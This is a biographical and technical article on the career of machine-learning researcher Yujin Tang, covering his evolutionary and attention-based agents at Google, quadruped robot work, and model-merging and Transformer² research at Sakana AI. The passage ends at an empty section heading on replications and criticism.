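# Yujin Tang: a research career from Google Brain in Tokyo to Sakana AI

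## Education, posts and collaborators

Yujin Tang (湯聿津) is a machine-learning researcher at Sakana AI in Tokyo. The company's research draws on collective intelligence, the idea that many limited or specialised parts can together do what none of them can do alone. He previously worked at Google's research laboratory in the same city. He lists his interests as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), robotics, evolutionary algorithms and generative models. His work with evolutionary algorithms, which improve an AI system by random variation and selection, is the most distinctive. He applied them first to small networks that control simulated agents and later to large language models.

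His latest recorded post, from June 2026, is "Team & Project Lead" for Fugu, a Sakana AI product in which one language model decides which other models should work on a request. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), which lists him in that role, also credits thirteen other people: five core contributors for the model, three for the infrastructure, and five other contributors. Sakana AI adds that because the team was so small, most members contributed well beyond a single role. The credits therefore establish that he was in charge, but they are much weaker evidence of who designed which component.

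On his home page, Tang calls himself a research scientist at Sakana AI. The newest papers there are from 2025, so the text may well predate the Fugu launch, and a research scientist can also lead a project. It is less clear whether he still leads the team. Fugu has changed since June, with two new versions in September (Sakana AI, *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2*, 2026). In early December 2026, the leadership list on Sakana AI's *About* page had the three founders, the chief scientific advisor and the chief financial officer, but not Tang. He was also not among the speakers at the company's October symposium, according to its account published a week later (Sakana AI, 2026). A project lead might easily be missing from both, so neither absence is evidence that he has left the role.

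### Studies, early papers and a namesake

Tang earned a bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a master's at Waseda University in Tokyo, and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Tokyo. He does not give dates for these degrees.

Tang's page on CSAuthors, a bibliographic database, lists five papers from 2016 to 2018 as his earliest. Four deal with time series or other sequences of data, and the fifth is about giving people feedback on facial expressions during video support chats. They have little to do with evolution or robots. One of the four is about detecting people's everyday activities from coarse readings of their electricity use. Another classifies time series using a sequence-to-sequence model with attention, a mechanism by which a network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Attention returns in a different form in his work on simulated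 agents. A 2017 paper on predicting failures names two techniques in its title, adaptive multi-scale sampling and activation pattern regularization, and the initials of both reappear in the title of a 2018 paper on classifying sequences. The subjects suggest an industrial laboratory, but the entries give only titles, venues and years, not his employer.

The CSAuthors database has to be used with care because it combines at least two people named Yujin Tang. The other Yujin Tang also studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong, earning a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering from 2017 to 2021, then did a master's in data science in Shenzhen and research on weather forecasting and computer vision. Three papers on the namesake's home page also appear in the CSAuthors list: VMRNN, a model for forecasting how images change over time; PostRainBench, a benchmark for rainfall prediction; and a 2020 paper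 on predicting ovarian cancer from protein data.

The namesake started university in September 2017 and can hardly have written conference papers on time series in 2016, so the Tokyo researcher is the likely author of the early group. Among the later papers, PatchMixer (forecasting time series), PredFormer (predicting in space and time) and Mamba-Adaptor (visual recognition) fit the namesake's fields much better than the Tokyo researcher's, although the namesake's page does not mention them. A 2020 paper on exercise injuries to bone and tendon could belong to either of them or to a third person. So of the 40 papers on the CSAuthors page, three are certainly not the Tokyo researcher's and another three or four probably are not. A count of his papers based on such a database will be too high and will give a wrong picture of his subjects.

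### From Google to Sakana AI

Tang lists only one post between his early papers and Sakana AI, as a research scientist at "Google DeepMind (formerly Google Brain)" in Tokyo. In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain, its own deep-learning group, with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Tang's wording implies that he was still there after the merger.

The subjects of Tang's papers suggest an arrival at Google between 2018 and 2020. The bibliography on *Yujin Tang* lists a 2018 paper on sequences, nothing for 2019, and papers on different subjects in 2020, including one on training robots to move with agility and another on evolving agents whose decisions a person can interpret. A printed affiliation would be better evidence than this change of subject.

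The end of Tang's time at Google is easier to date. According to Sakana AI, David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded the company in July 2023, so Tang cannot have joined before then. By early 2025 he had published a journal paper with Ha and Takuya Akiba, now the company's chief scientist, and a conference paper with two other colleagues who later worked on Fugu. He therefore moved within eighteen months or so of the founding, and probably not near the end of that period, since a journal article usually appears long after the work. For the same reason, publication years are a poor guide to when he changed jobs, as robotics papers he had worked on at Google could still have been coming out after he left.

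### Collaborators

Tang's longest documented collaboration is with Ha, who led the research team at Google Brain in Tokyo. In 2022 they published *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, a survey of how neural network design had drawn on ideas about groups of simple interacting units. The survey still describes the research programme they share. Four years later, Sakana AI cited it in the Fugu report for the point that a group of limited individuals can outperform any one member. Ha is also a co-author of the work on evolutionary model merging, which searches for good ways to build a new model from the weights or layers of existing ones, and of a textbook on neuroevolution.

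Akiba, first author of the merging paper, has since changed direction. At the October 2026 symposium he announced that Sakana AI would train a series of language models from scratch, with a small first model due in spring 2027 if all goes well. Fugu, by contrast, uses existing models, many of them from other companies.

Qi Sun and Edoardo Cetin have been Tang's closest collaborators on language models. The three of them wrote Transformer², a method for adapting a language model to a task by adjusting a small set of numbers inside its weight matrices. With Jinglue Xu, Stefan Nielsen and Peter Schwendeman they then wrote Trinity and the Conductor, the two research systems behind Fugu, and both Sun and Cetin are core contributors to the Fugu model itself. (A misprint in the credits turns Sun's first name into "Oi"; the reference list of the same report has it right.)

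| Work | Authors, in printed order | Published |
|---|---|---|
| *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning* | Ha, Tang | 2022, journal |
| Evolutionary model merging | Akiba, Shing, Tang, Sun, Ha | 2025, journal |
| Transformer² | Sun, Cetin, Tang | 2025, conference |
| Conductor | Nielsen, Cetin, Schwendeman, Sun, Xu, Tang | 2025, preprint |
| Trinity | Xu, Sun, Schwendeman, Nielsen, Cetin, Tang | 2025, preprint; 2026, conference |
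| *Neuroevolution* | Risi, Tang, Ha, Miikkulainen | 2026, textbook |

On machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Tang is last on Transformer², the Conductor and Trinity, which Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* announcement lists as a paper at ICLR 2026, one of the field's main conferences. This fits his credit as team lead, but author order is only a convention and doesn't show how much of each method he contributed.

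The AI Scientist, a well-known Sakana AI project, is not one of Tang's. It uses language models to carry out a whole machine learning research project, from generating an idea and writing and running the code for the experiments to writing and reviewing the paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received an average reviewer score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew it, having decided in advance to withdraw any machine-written paper.

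Yutaro Yamada, Robert Tjarko Lange, Cong Lu, Chris Lu, Shengran Hu, Jakob Foerster, David Ha and Jeff Clune wrote that account. In their statement of contributions, they credit Cong Lu and Chris Lu with the original ideas, and Ha and Clune with overall guidance. Tang appears only in the acknowledgements, where they thank him, Akiba and eleven others for feedback. The mistake is easy to make, because Tang shares an employer with several of the authors and has often written with Ha.

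### Neuroevolution and evolution strategies

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights, and training means finding good values for them. The standard method is to calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then shift all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Neuroevolution instead keeps a population of candidate networks, scores each one on the task, and varies the best ones to make the next population, all without a gradient. Some versions also vary the network's structure.

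An evolution strategy is a particularly simple method of this kind. It stores a current best guess, a vector of parameters *m*, and a step size σ. In each generation, it draws several random vectors *z* from a bell curve centred on zero and forms a candidate *m* + σ*z* from each. It then scores every candidate, keeps the best few, and averages them to get the new *m*, giving more weight to the better ones.

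In a simple example, a single parameter starts at 1.0, the step size is 0.5, and the score improves as the parameter gets closer to 2. Four random draws of +1, −1, +0.4 and −0.2 give the candidates 1.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9. The two closest to the target are 1.5 and 1.2, and with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 the new guess is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.41. If the same draws came up again, the next generation would reach 1.82. The algorithm uses only the four scores per generation, without needing the location of the target or the slope of the score. For a neural network, the parameter is a vector of perhaps thousands of weights, and each score requires running the network through the whole task, such as driving a simulated car for a lap.

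The method is appealing because it works with any score, such as a distance covered or a yes or no. The system that produces the score can include steps that gradients can't pass through, such as a physics simulator or a call to another company's language model. The drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, because every generation needs many complete runs. Each run returns only one number, whereas a gradient gives separate information for each weight. With very many parameters, most random directions are useless, so in practice evolution strategies work best when there are few parameters to tune.

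The example also shows a weakness of the simple version, its fixed step size. A step of 0.5 is sensible at a distance of 1 from the target but far too large at a distance of 0.05. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) adjusts the step size as it runs and uses the successful candidates to learn in which directions to vary. If good candidates keep combining a higher value of one weight with a lower value of another, later draws will produce that combination more often. This requires storing a relation between every pair of parameters, which comes to 500,500 numbers for 1,000 parameters. A variant called sep-CMA-ES stores only one scale per parameter, or 1,000 numbers in the same case, but it cannot learn that two parameters should change together.

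## Simulated agents and robots: the research at Google

CMA-ES is practical only for small networks, but a network that plays a game from the screen is usually large because it has to process every pixel. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) avoided this problem with an agent that discards most of the image before choosing an action. They presented the work at GECCO, a major conference on evolutionary computation. The paper lists Tang's affiliation as Google Brain, Tokyo, so he must have been there by March 2020. He is the first author, as he is on his other main experimental papers from Google.

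### An agent that sees ten patches

The agent shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and slides a window of 7 by 7 pixels across it, four pixels at a time. The window has 23 positions in each direction, which makes 529 overlapping patches. Self-attention compares every patch with every other and produces a 529-by-529 table of weights, in which each row adds up to 1. The agent adds up each patch's column to measure its importance and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. It passes only the coordinates of their centres, twenty numbers in all, to a small recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier frames), which turns them into an action.

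The attention part has 1,184 adjustable parameters and the controller 2,483, for a total of 3,667. CMA-ES has to store a relation for each pair of parameters, about 6.7 million in all, which is manageable. One of the rival agents, a "world model" that Ha had built with Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018, had 4.7 million parameters, and CMA-ES would have to store about eleven trillion relations for it. Evolution also suits the design because gradients can't pass through the step that ranks the patches and keeps only ten.

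Tang and colleagues tested the agent on two games. In CarRacing, the tiles of the track are worth 1,000 points in total, and each time step subtracts 0.1. The agent averaged 914 over 100 runs, which is the score for covering the whole track in 860 steps. A score of 900 counts as solving the game. In DoomTakeCover, a shooting game in which the player can only dodge fireballs, each step survived earns a point. The agent averaged 1,125, above the 750 required to solve the game.

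The world model had scored 906 in the driving game and 1,092 in the shooting game. The lead of Tang's agent in the shooting game means little, because scores there varied between runs with a standard deviation of nearly 600. The small size of its network is impressive, but the abstract's figure of at least 1,000 times fewer parameters applies to the world model and not to every rival. An agent trained with PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, had only about 120 times as many parameters as Tang's and scored 865 in the driving game.

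The team then changed how the games looked without retraining any of the agents. The table gives average scores over 100 runs, and the team reran the older agents itself to get their scores.

| Game and change | Ten-patch agent | World model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, unchanged | 914 | 901 | 865 |
| Driving, altered colours | 866 | 655 | 505 |
| Driving, black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 615 |
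| Driving, red blob on the grass | 898 | 446 | 855 |
| Shooting, unchanged | 1,125 | 959 | – |
| Shooting, higher walls | 934 | 243 | – |
| Shooting, new floor texture | 1,120 | 218 | – |
| Shooting, floating text | 1,035 | 240 | – |

The ten-patch agent held up best throughout, although the blob hardly affected the PPO agent either. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit an attention-based method and left the important objects alone. The ten-patch agent failed under larger changes. When they put online videos behind the road, the agent focused on a cat in one of them, and on a background of random noise its score fell to −58. When they drew a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed into it and drove there.

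The title calls the agents self-interpretable because anyone can draw the ten chosen patches on the screen and watch them move. In the driving game, they lie mostly along the edge of the road and shift to a bend before the car turns. The patches reliably show where the agent looks, since the controller receives nothing else from the picture. They don't show why the agent then steers left, which depends on what the controller does with the coordinates. In the shooting game, for instance, some patches sit on the player's portrait at the bottom of the screen. The team suspects that the controller uses them as fixed points for judging the distance of fireballs, but the patches alone can't confirm this.

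The team also trained an agent from scratch on the noisy background. It picked only patches of noise, never the road, yet it averaged 577 points. Its attention map doesn't explain how it stayed on the track.

### Inputs in any order

Tang and Ha next addressed the weakness with new backgrounds in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), though the paper is mainly about the order of a network's inputs. An ordinary network needs each input in a fixed place, so if someone swaps two sensor cables on a robot, its controller will probably fail. Tang and Ha, who contributed equally to the paper, wanted a controller that would work regardless of input order.

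They solve this by sending each input to its own small module. The modules all have identical parameters, and each receives only one reading, or one patch of the screen, together with the agent's last action. It computes a value and a key from these, and the key determines how much weight the value gets. Attention then adds up the weighted values.

In an example with two inputs, reading A makes a module produce the value 3 with a weight of 0.25, and reading B makes it produce 5 with a weight of 0.75. With A on the first input and B on the second, the sum is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5. Swapping the readings leaves the sum at 4.5, because each value and its weight move with the reading. In an ordinary layer the weights belong to the positions, so the same swap would give 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.5. The real system computes many such sums at once, and the same argument applies to each.

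The modules need the last action to identify their inputs. On a legged robot, many joint readings have the same range and change in similar ways. They differ in how each responds when the robot moves a particular joint.

In the simplest test, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, using five readings as input. Shuffling the readings cut an ordinary network's average score from 593 to 38, while the new agent scored 472 before and 471 after. Tang and Ha then added five channels of pure noise, halving the attention layer's output by hand to allow for the extra inputs, and the agent still scored 461. The score of an ordinary network with ten inputs fell to 137 when noise replaced half of them. When nothing was shuffled, the new agent scored about 20% lower than the ordinary network, which Tang and Ha attributed to the time its modules need at the start of each run to identify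 their signals.

To test missing inputs, they used the video game Pong, cutting the screen into 196 patches and shuffling them. The agent learned by imitating an existing player and reached the perfect score of 21, but it did worse as they removed more patches. An agent trained with 80% of the patches missing rarely won under those conditions but did fairly well with the whole screen, so it could use information it had never had in training.

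The two-input argument covers a shuffle before the run begins. In the middle of a run, a module may have built up a memory of one signal and suddenly receive another. Tang and Ha measured the cost by reshuffling at regular intervals:

| Reshuffle | Cart and pole | Four-legged "ant" | Pong | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 472 | 2,576 | 21 | 801 |
| Every 500 steps | 407 | 2,548 | 18 | 805 |
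| Every 100 steps | 242 | 2,406 | −10 | 768 |
| Every 25 steps | 107 | 2,053 | −20 | 732 |

The simulated ant and the car hardly suffered. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, frequent shuffling was ruinous.

For the driving game, they put the new layer in front of the ten-patch agent and tried four unfamiliar background pictures. The old agent scored below zero on all of them, while the new one scored 646, 503, 661 and 171. On the normal track, the new agent scored 801, which was lower than the old agent's score. They also tried the old agent with NetRand, another technique for handling unfamiliar scenes. It clearly did best on one of the four backgrounds and failed completely on another.

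Training the cart-and-pole agent took about three days on 256 processors. It ran for 14,000 generations of 4,096 runs each, or about 57 million attempts to swing up the pole. The driving agent took ten days. *Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (2025) is a later attempt to make such networks learn faster by changing the attention step.

### EvoJAX

Tang addressed the problem of speed with a software toolkit, *EvoJAX* (Tang, Tian and Ha, 2022). Evolution strategies usually run as many separate processes, each with its own copy of the network and the simulated task. *EvoJAX* instead keeps a single network and treats the weights of all the candidates as data to feed through it. It also runs the simulated tasks as one batch, so an accelerator, a chip that performs the same calculation on many numbers at once, can score a whole population together.

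EvoJAX speeds up each generation but does not necessarily reduce the number of generations needed. On a hard version of the cart-and-pole task, training took 2 minutes instead of 37. The benefit depends on a simulator that can run in batches, which rules out much existing software. Without one, communication between processes becomes the bottleneck. *TensorNEAT* (2025), a later library that cites EvoJAX, uses graphics processors for a method that evolves the structure of networks as well as their weights.

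### Four-legged robots

Tang worked on robots over the same period, with Tatsuya Harada of the University of Tokyo and colleagues at Google. The first of these papers, *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* (Tang, Tan and Harada, 2020), lists Tang under both the university and Google, so he was probably finishing his doctorate while employed at Google. In the paper, a simulated four-legged robot became agile by chasing a floating dot that was learning to escape. The dot didn't have to walk, so it only had to learn to dodge.

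They trained the chaser and the fugitives in turn, using CMA-ES for both. After each round of chasing, they evolved a new group of fugitives from scratch, added half of them to the chaser's opponents, and kept the rest for testing. Scoring the fugitives by simply reversing the chaser's score would have taught them to run straight into the chaser, because ending the chase early also ended their penalties.

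The robot trained against varied opponents caught 98% of the fugitives kept for testing, while one trained against a single opponent caught 51%. This test favoured the first robot, because the fugitives were generated by the same process as its training opponents. In a more neutral test, with targets moving along wavy curves, the figures were 97% and 65%. Variety among the opponents clearly mattered. The robot with one opponent had learned to beat a sideways dodge by running fast, and couldn't turn sharply. All the training and testing took place in simulation, and the team left the move to a real robot for later work.

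Three years later, *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did run on a real robot. Language models contain a lot of information about how animals move, but they can't directly produce the motor commands that keep a robot upright. *SayTap* therefore puts a table of foot contacts between the language model and the motor commands. OpenAI's GPT-4 turns a user's command into a speed and a table, in which 1 means that a foot is on the ground and 0 that it is in the air. A separate controller moves the legs to match.

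Here is one cycle of pacing, a gait in which the two legs on the same side move together:

| Foot | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Front left | 1111111110000 |
| Front right | 0000111111111 |
| Rear left | 1111111110000 |
| Rear right | 0000111111111 |

Each digit lasts 0.02 seconds, as Tang and Yu (2023) explain in a blog post about the work. For the first four columns, or 0.08 seconds, the robot stands on its left feet with the right ones in the air. All four feet are down for the next five columns, and then for the last four it stands on the right feet alone. The cycle takes 0.26 seconds and repeats. Swapping the two rear rows would turn it into a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. (The post's byline still has Tang at Google on 29 August 2023, so he had probably not joined Sakana AI when it was founded the month before.)

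The controller receives five columns of the table at a time, along with the target speed and readings from the robot's body, and outputs a target position for each of the twelve joints. It was trained in simulation, this time with PPO instead of evolution, and the score included a penalty for each foot that was wrongly on or off the ground. A program generated random tables for five kinds of movement, including standing still and standing on three legs, so training did not involve GPT-4. Training took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

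Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 25 commands, five times each, and used a program to check the resulting tables. They report one real exception to its success, a trot on the spot with a moment when all four feet are off the ground. GPT-4 got this right once in five tries, and in one of the failures it added a fifth row, filled with zeros, although the robot has only four feet. If the other commands never failed, 121 of the 125 tables were correct.

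The team also tried two other ways of linking language to movement. Having GPT-4 describe each leg's rhythm with a sine function worked worst. Having it choose from the five named movements worked better but failed on nine commands. Four of these asked the robot to lift a particular leg, and failed only because the set-up picked the leg at random. The team says an extra setting could have fixed this. With that fix, choosing from a list might have handled about 80% of the commands. The contact table's remaining advantage is in unusual requests, such as moving one leg faster than the others.

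These figures measure whether the table was correct, not whether the robot walked. The controller had trained on only five kinds of movement, so it might fail to follow a correct table for a new one. The team ran the controller on a physical robot, a Unitree A1, without further training. They showed the results in pictures and video but gave no success rate. They also judged by eye how the robot responded to five vague commands. When told of a picnic, for example, it jumped up and down, but the team's instructions to GPT-4 had already linked that kind of jumping with happiness.

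The two robot papers have opposite strengths as evidence. A simulator can repeat a chase a hundred times under controlled conditions, which makes it good for comparing methods. But it leaves out whatever its makers didn't model, and a controller can come to depend on those omissions. The SayTap demonstration shows that its controller could make a real machine follow several gaits, but not how often the robot would fall or how it would cope with wet grass or a worn motor. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software project, has since made a dataset from SayTap available to other researchers.

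### A survey and a textbook

The sensory neuron paper grew out of research on neural cellular automata, grids of cells that all run the same small network and communicate only with their neighbours. Tang and Ha replaced contact between neighbours with attention, which lets any module affect the result regardless of its position. Two months later, they placed such work in a wider field with a survey, *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning* (Ha and Tang, 2021). They again state that they contributed equally, although Ha is listed first.

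Tang and Ha later joined Sebastian Risi and Risto Miikkulainen to write *Neuroevolution*, a textbook on the field. Risi had earlier developed a genetic algorithm with Kenneth Stanley that was one of the methods compared with the ten-patch agent in 2020. It scored 903 in the driving game, and the agent scored 914. The book took four years to write, became free to read online in November 2025, and came out in print in 2026.

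## Adapting and merging language models at Sakana AI

The networks Tang evolved at Google had a few thousand weights, but the language models he worked on at Sakana AI have billions. He and his colleagues therefore left the trained weights largely unchanged and searched for a much smaller set of numbers that control how those weights are combined or rescaled.

### Evolving a merge

By early 2024, language models merged by enthusiasts filled the top of a popular leaderboard for open models. The enthusiasts found their merging recipes mostly by intuition and trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) instead used an evolution strategy to find recipes that mix the models' weights, rearrange their layers or do both.

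Mixing weights works when the models are fine-tuned from the same base model, meaning each was trained further on narrower data. Subtracting the base weights from each model's weights gives the changes made by fine-tuning. The merge adds a weighted sum of these changes to the base weights. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in a Japanese version and 0.9 in a mathematical one. The changes are +0.4 and −0.1, so with a mixing weight of 0.5 for each, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.15.

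The two changes have opposite signs here, so they partly cancel. The team reduced such interference with two existing techniques, DARE and TIES. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. TIES drops the smallest changes, works out whether the remaining changes to each weight are positive or negative on balance, and combines only those with that sign. For each of the three source models, the evolution strategy had to find a mixing weight and the share of changes to keep, which made six numbers in total. The team also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable improvement.

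Two language models can be merged by rearranging their layers without changing the weights. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next, and a merged model can take a route through the layers of both models. With 32 layers in each model and a route of 60 steps, there are about 10¹⁰⁹ possible routes. The team narrowed the search by placing all 64 layers in order, repeating that sequence three times, and giving each of the 192 positions a switch that includes or skips the layer. That still leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. CMA-ES can search them because each switch is an ordinary number that includes its layer when it is above zero. A layer may receive input unlike any it received in its original model, so the search also sets scaling factors for the jumps between layers.

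According to the paper's statement of contributions, Tang directed the work on layers and established the methods for combining it with weight mixing, while Akiba started the project and the experiments on mixing weights. This division of work fits Tang's earlier research. The layer search ran on his EvoJAX toolkit for 100 generations of 128 candidates each.

### The Japanese mathematics test

The main experiment started from three 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma was good at Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel were good at mathematics in English. The team tested the merged models on the Japanese part of MGSM, a set of 250 school-level word problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The team also measured general Japanese ability as the average score on nine tasks.

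| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| All three, mixed with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| All three, evolved mix of weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Abel and Shisa Gamma, evolved layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved mix and Shisa Gamma, evolved layers | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| WizardMath, fine-tuned with LoRA | 43.2 | 55.9 |
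| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

The fourth and fifth rows use the same models and the same merging technique, so the 17-point difference comes from the search. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, did worse on the same data and also weakened WizardMath's general Japanese. With only 250 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six points. The lead over standard settings is well outside that margin, but the further gain from rearranging layers is only eight questions and could easily be chance.

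The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a capability that neither parent model had. The combination of Japanese and mathematical ability was new, but the separate abilities were less so. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K, the English benchmark from which the Japanese problems come, so most of its trouble was evidently with Japanese. In a later experiment with larger models, Akiba and colleagues found two main patterns among the questions that rearranging layers had fixed. In one, the mathematical model had already reasoned correctly, but in English.

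The evolved mix also scored 70.5 across nine general Japanese tasks, compared with 68.3 for a Japanese model with ten times as many parameters. However, one of the nine tasks involves the same kind of mathematics, and it accounts for about half of the improvement over Shisa Gamma.

A search that scores a thousand recipes may settle on one that happens to suit the questions used for scoring. To avoid this, the team ran the search on 1,069 other GSM8K problems, translated into Japanese, and kept the 250 test problems separate. They did not use GSM8K's training problems because the mathematical models had already learned from them. According to Sakana AI (2024), the team ran the final model on the test problems only once. A recipe of six numbers also has little capacity to memorise the answers to 1,069 problems.

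Despite these precautions, the result is weak evidence about other kinds of mathematics, because the search and test problems come from the same collection. For the layer experiments, the team tried every combination of source models and reported the best scores, which may therefore be slightly too high. The order of the source models alone can matter a lot. When the team repeated the experiment with models of 13 billion parameters, one order scored 23.2% and the reverse scored 12.8%. Mixing weights also worked at that size, combining source models that scored 13.2% and 8.0% into one that scored 31.2%.

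Two widely used software packages, mergekit and Optuna Hub, have since adopted the method. The 2026 survey reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores to choose each new trial, finds competitive mixes with far fewer evaluations than evolution. It is less suited to rearranging layers, where the search involves many yes-or-no choices. Another limitation is the need to divide the weights into fixed groups by hand before merging. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduced an evolutionary method that moves the boundaries between groups during the search.

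### Transformer² and singular-value fine-tuning

*Transformer-Squared* (Sun, Cetin and Tang, 2025) adapts a single model to different tasks instead of combining several models. Tang is the last author, but the paper lists all three as equal contributors, which suggests that he did more than supervise.

The method rests on a standard result in linear algebra: every weight matrix W is a product U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are output directions, and S has a list of strengths, the singular values, along its diagonal. For each input direction, the matrix measures how much of the input lies along it, multiplies that amount by the singular value, and sends the result out along the matching output direction. Singular-value fine-tuning (SVF) trains only a vector z that rescales the strengths:

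W′ = U (S diag(z)) Vᵀ

An entry of 1 in z leaves a component unchanged, 0 removes it, and a number above 1 amplifies it. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, and an input measures 2 and 4 along the two input directions. The outputs are 6 and 4. With z = (0.5, 1.5) they become 3 and 6, so the second component now contributes more than the first, although the directions are unchanged.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, z has 4,096 entries. LoRA at rank 16 trains two matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096, which have 131,072 entries in total, or 32 times as many.

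The team trained z by reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and −1 if wrong. A gradient method then adjusts z to make rewarded answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This works without worked solutions and requires only a way to check answers. A base model that almost never succeeds would learn little, though, because it would rarely earn a positive reward.

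The team trained separate vectors for school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming problems (MBPP-Pro) and science questions (ARC-Easy), and repeated this for three base models.

| Base model | Task | Unadapted (%) | LoRA (%) | SVF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 75.9 | 77.2 | 79.2 |
| | Programming | 64.7 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| | Science | 88.6 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 42.8 | 44.7 | 49.7 |
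| | Programming | 49.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| | Science | 81.7 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Mathematics | 85.3 | 77.3 | 88.3 |
| | Programming | 80.8 | 68.7 | 80.8 |
| | Science | 89.1 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

The abstract's claim that the method "consistently outperforms" LoRA is too strong. SVF did best on mathematics with every model, but the programming results are much closer. The programming scores are all consistent with a test of 99 problems. If that was its size, SVF solved two more problems than the original Llama 3 8B, and LoRA solved three more. On Llama 3 70B, SVF did not change the programming score and slightly lowered the science score. The team had adapted only half of that model's layers, to save memory.

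The comparison also varies both the adaptation method and the training signal, because LoRA learned by predicting the text of worked solutions while SVF learned from rewards. When the team restricted both methods to the attention matrices of Llama 3 8B, LoRA scored 77.2% on mathematics and SVF 76.2%. SVF scored higher only when it also rescaled the matrices between the attention steps.

### Choosing a vector at run time

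The "squared" in the name refers to two passes through the model. In the first, the model chooses which z to use, and in the second, it writes the answer with the rescaled weights. Sun and colleagues tried three ways of making this choice. The simplest is to prompt the model to label the question as mathematics, code, reasoning or "other". If the label is "other", the model keeps its original weights. Another is to use an extra z vector, trained to classify questions, for the first pass.

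The few-shot version mixes the trained vectors instead of choosing one: z′ = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃. For example, if a component is 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 in the three vectors and the α values are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, its mixed value is 0.60 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 1.06. The team searched for good α values with the cross-entropy method, a close relative of evolution strategies, and scored each candidate set on ten solved questions from the new task. The search takes up to 100 rounds but runs only once per task.

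The team tested these methods on three tasks for which it had trained no vectors: competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval) and harder science questions (ARC-Challenge). It did not run the classifier or few-shot versions on the largest model.

| Base model | Version | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unadapted | 24.5 | 61.0 | 80.6 |
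| | LoRA | 24.1 | 52.4 | 81.1 |
| | Prompt | 25.2 | 61.6 | 81.7 |
| | Classifier | 25.2 | 62.8 | 81.4 |
| | Few-shot | 25.5 | 63.0 | 82.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Unadapted | 13.0 | 43.3 | 71.8 |
| | LoRA | 13.2 | 37.8 | 75.8 |
| | Prompt | 11.9 | 43.9 | 72.4 |
| | Classifier | 11.6 | 43.9 | 74.8 |
| | Few-shot | 13.4 | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Unadapted | 40.6 | 78.7 | 87.6 |
| | LoRA | 25.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
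| | Prompt | 40.4 | 79.9 | 88.5 |

Most of the gains over the unadapted models are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the prompt version's improvement on Llama 3 8B amounts to one more problem solved. On Mistral, both the prompt and the classifier versions lowered the score on competition mathematics. The few-shot version did better, but it had ten solved examples to learn from. The team also tried several configurations of it and, having no separate validation set, reported the one that did best on the test questions, so its scores are probably a little high. LoRA had a similar advantage because the team reported its best checkpoint for each task, but it still did much worse than the unadapted model in several cases.

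The extra pass adds proportionally more time when answers are short. With the prompt version, the first pass took 13% as long as the second on competition mathematics, 19% on programming and 47% on the science questions, where the multiple-choice answers are so short that reading the question takes up much of the time. The few-shot search takes longer. A reduced version with three examples and ten rounds took about 11 minutes on the science task and scored 82.1%, compared with 82.6% for the full search.

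"Self-adaptive" therefore has a narrow meaning here. The model selects or mixes vectors that the team trained beforehand on a fixed set of tasks. Answering questions does not change those vectors, so the model gets better at a new subject only if someone trains a new vector or runs the few-shot search. *Transformer²*, Sakana AI's announcement of the work, describes models that keep learning over time as a future goal.

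### Replications and criticism

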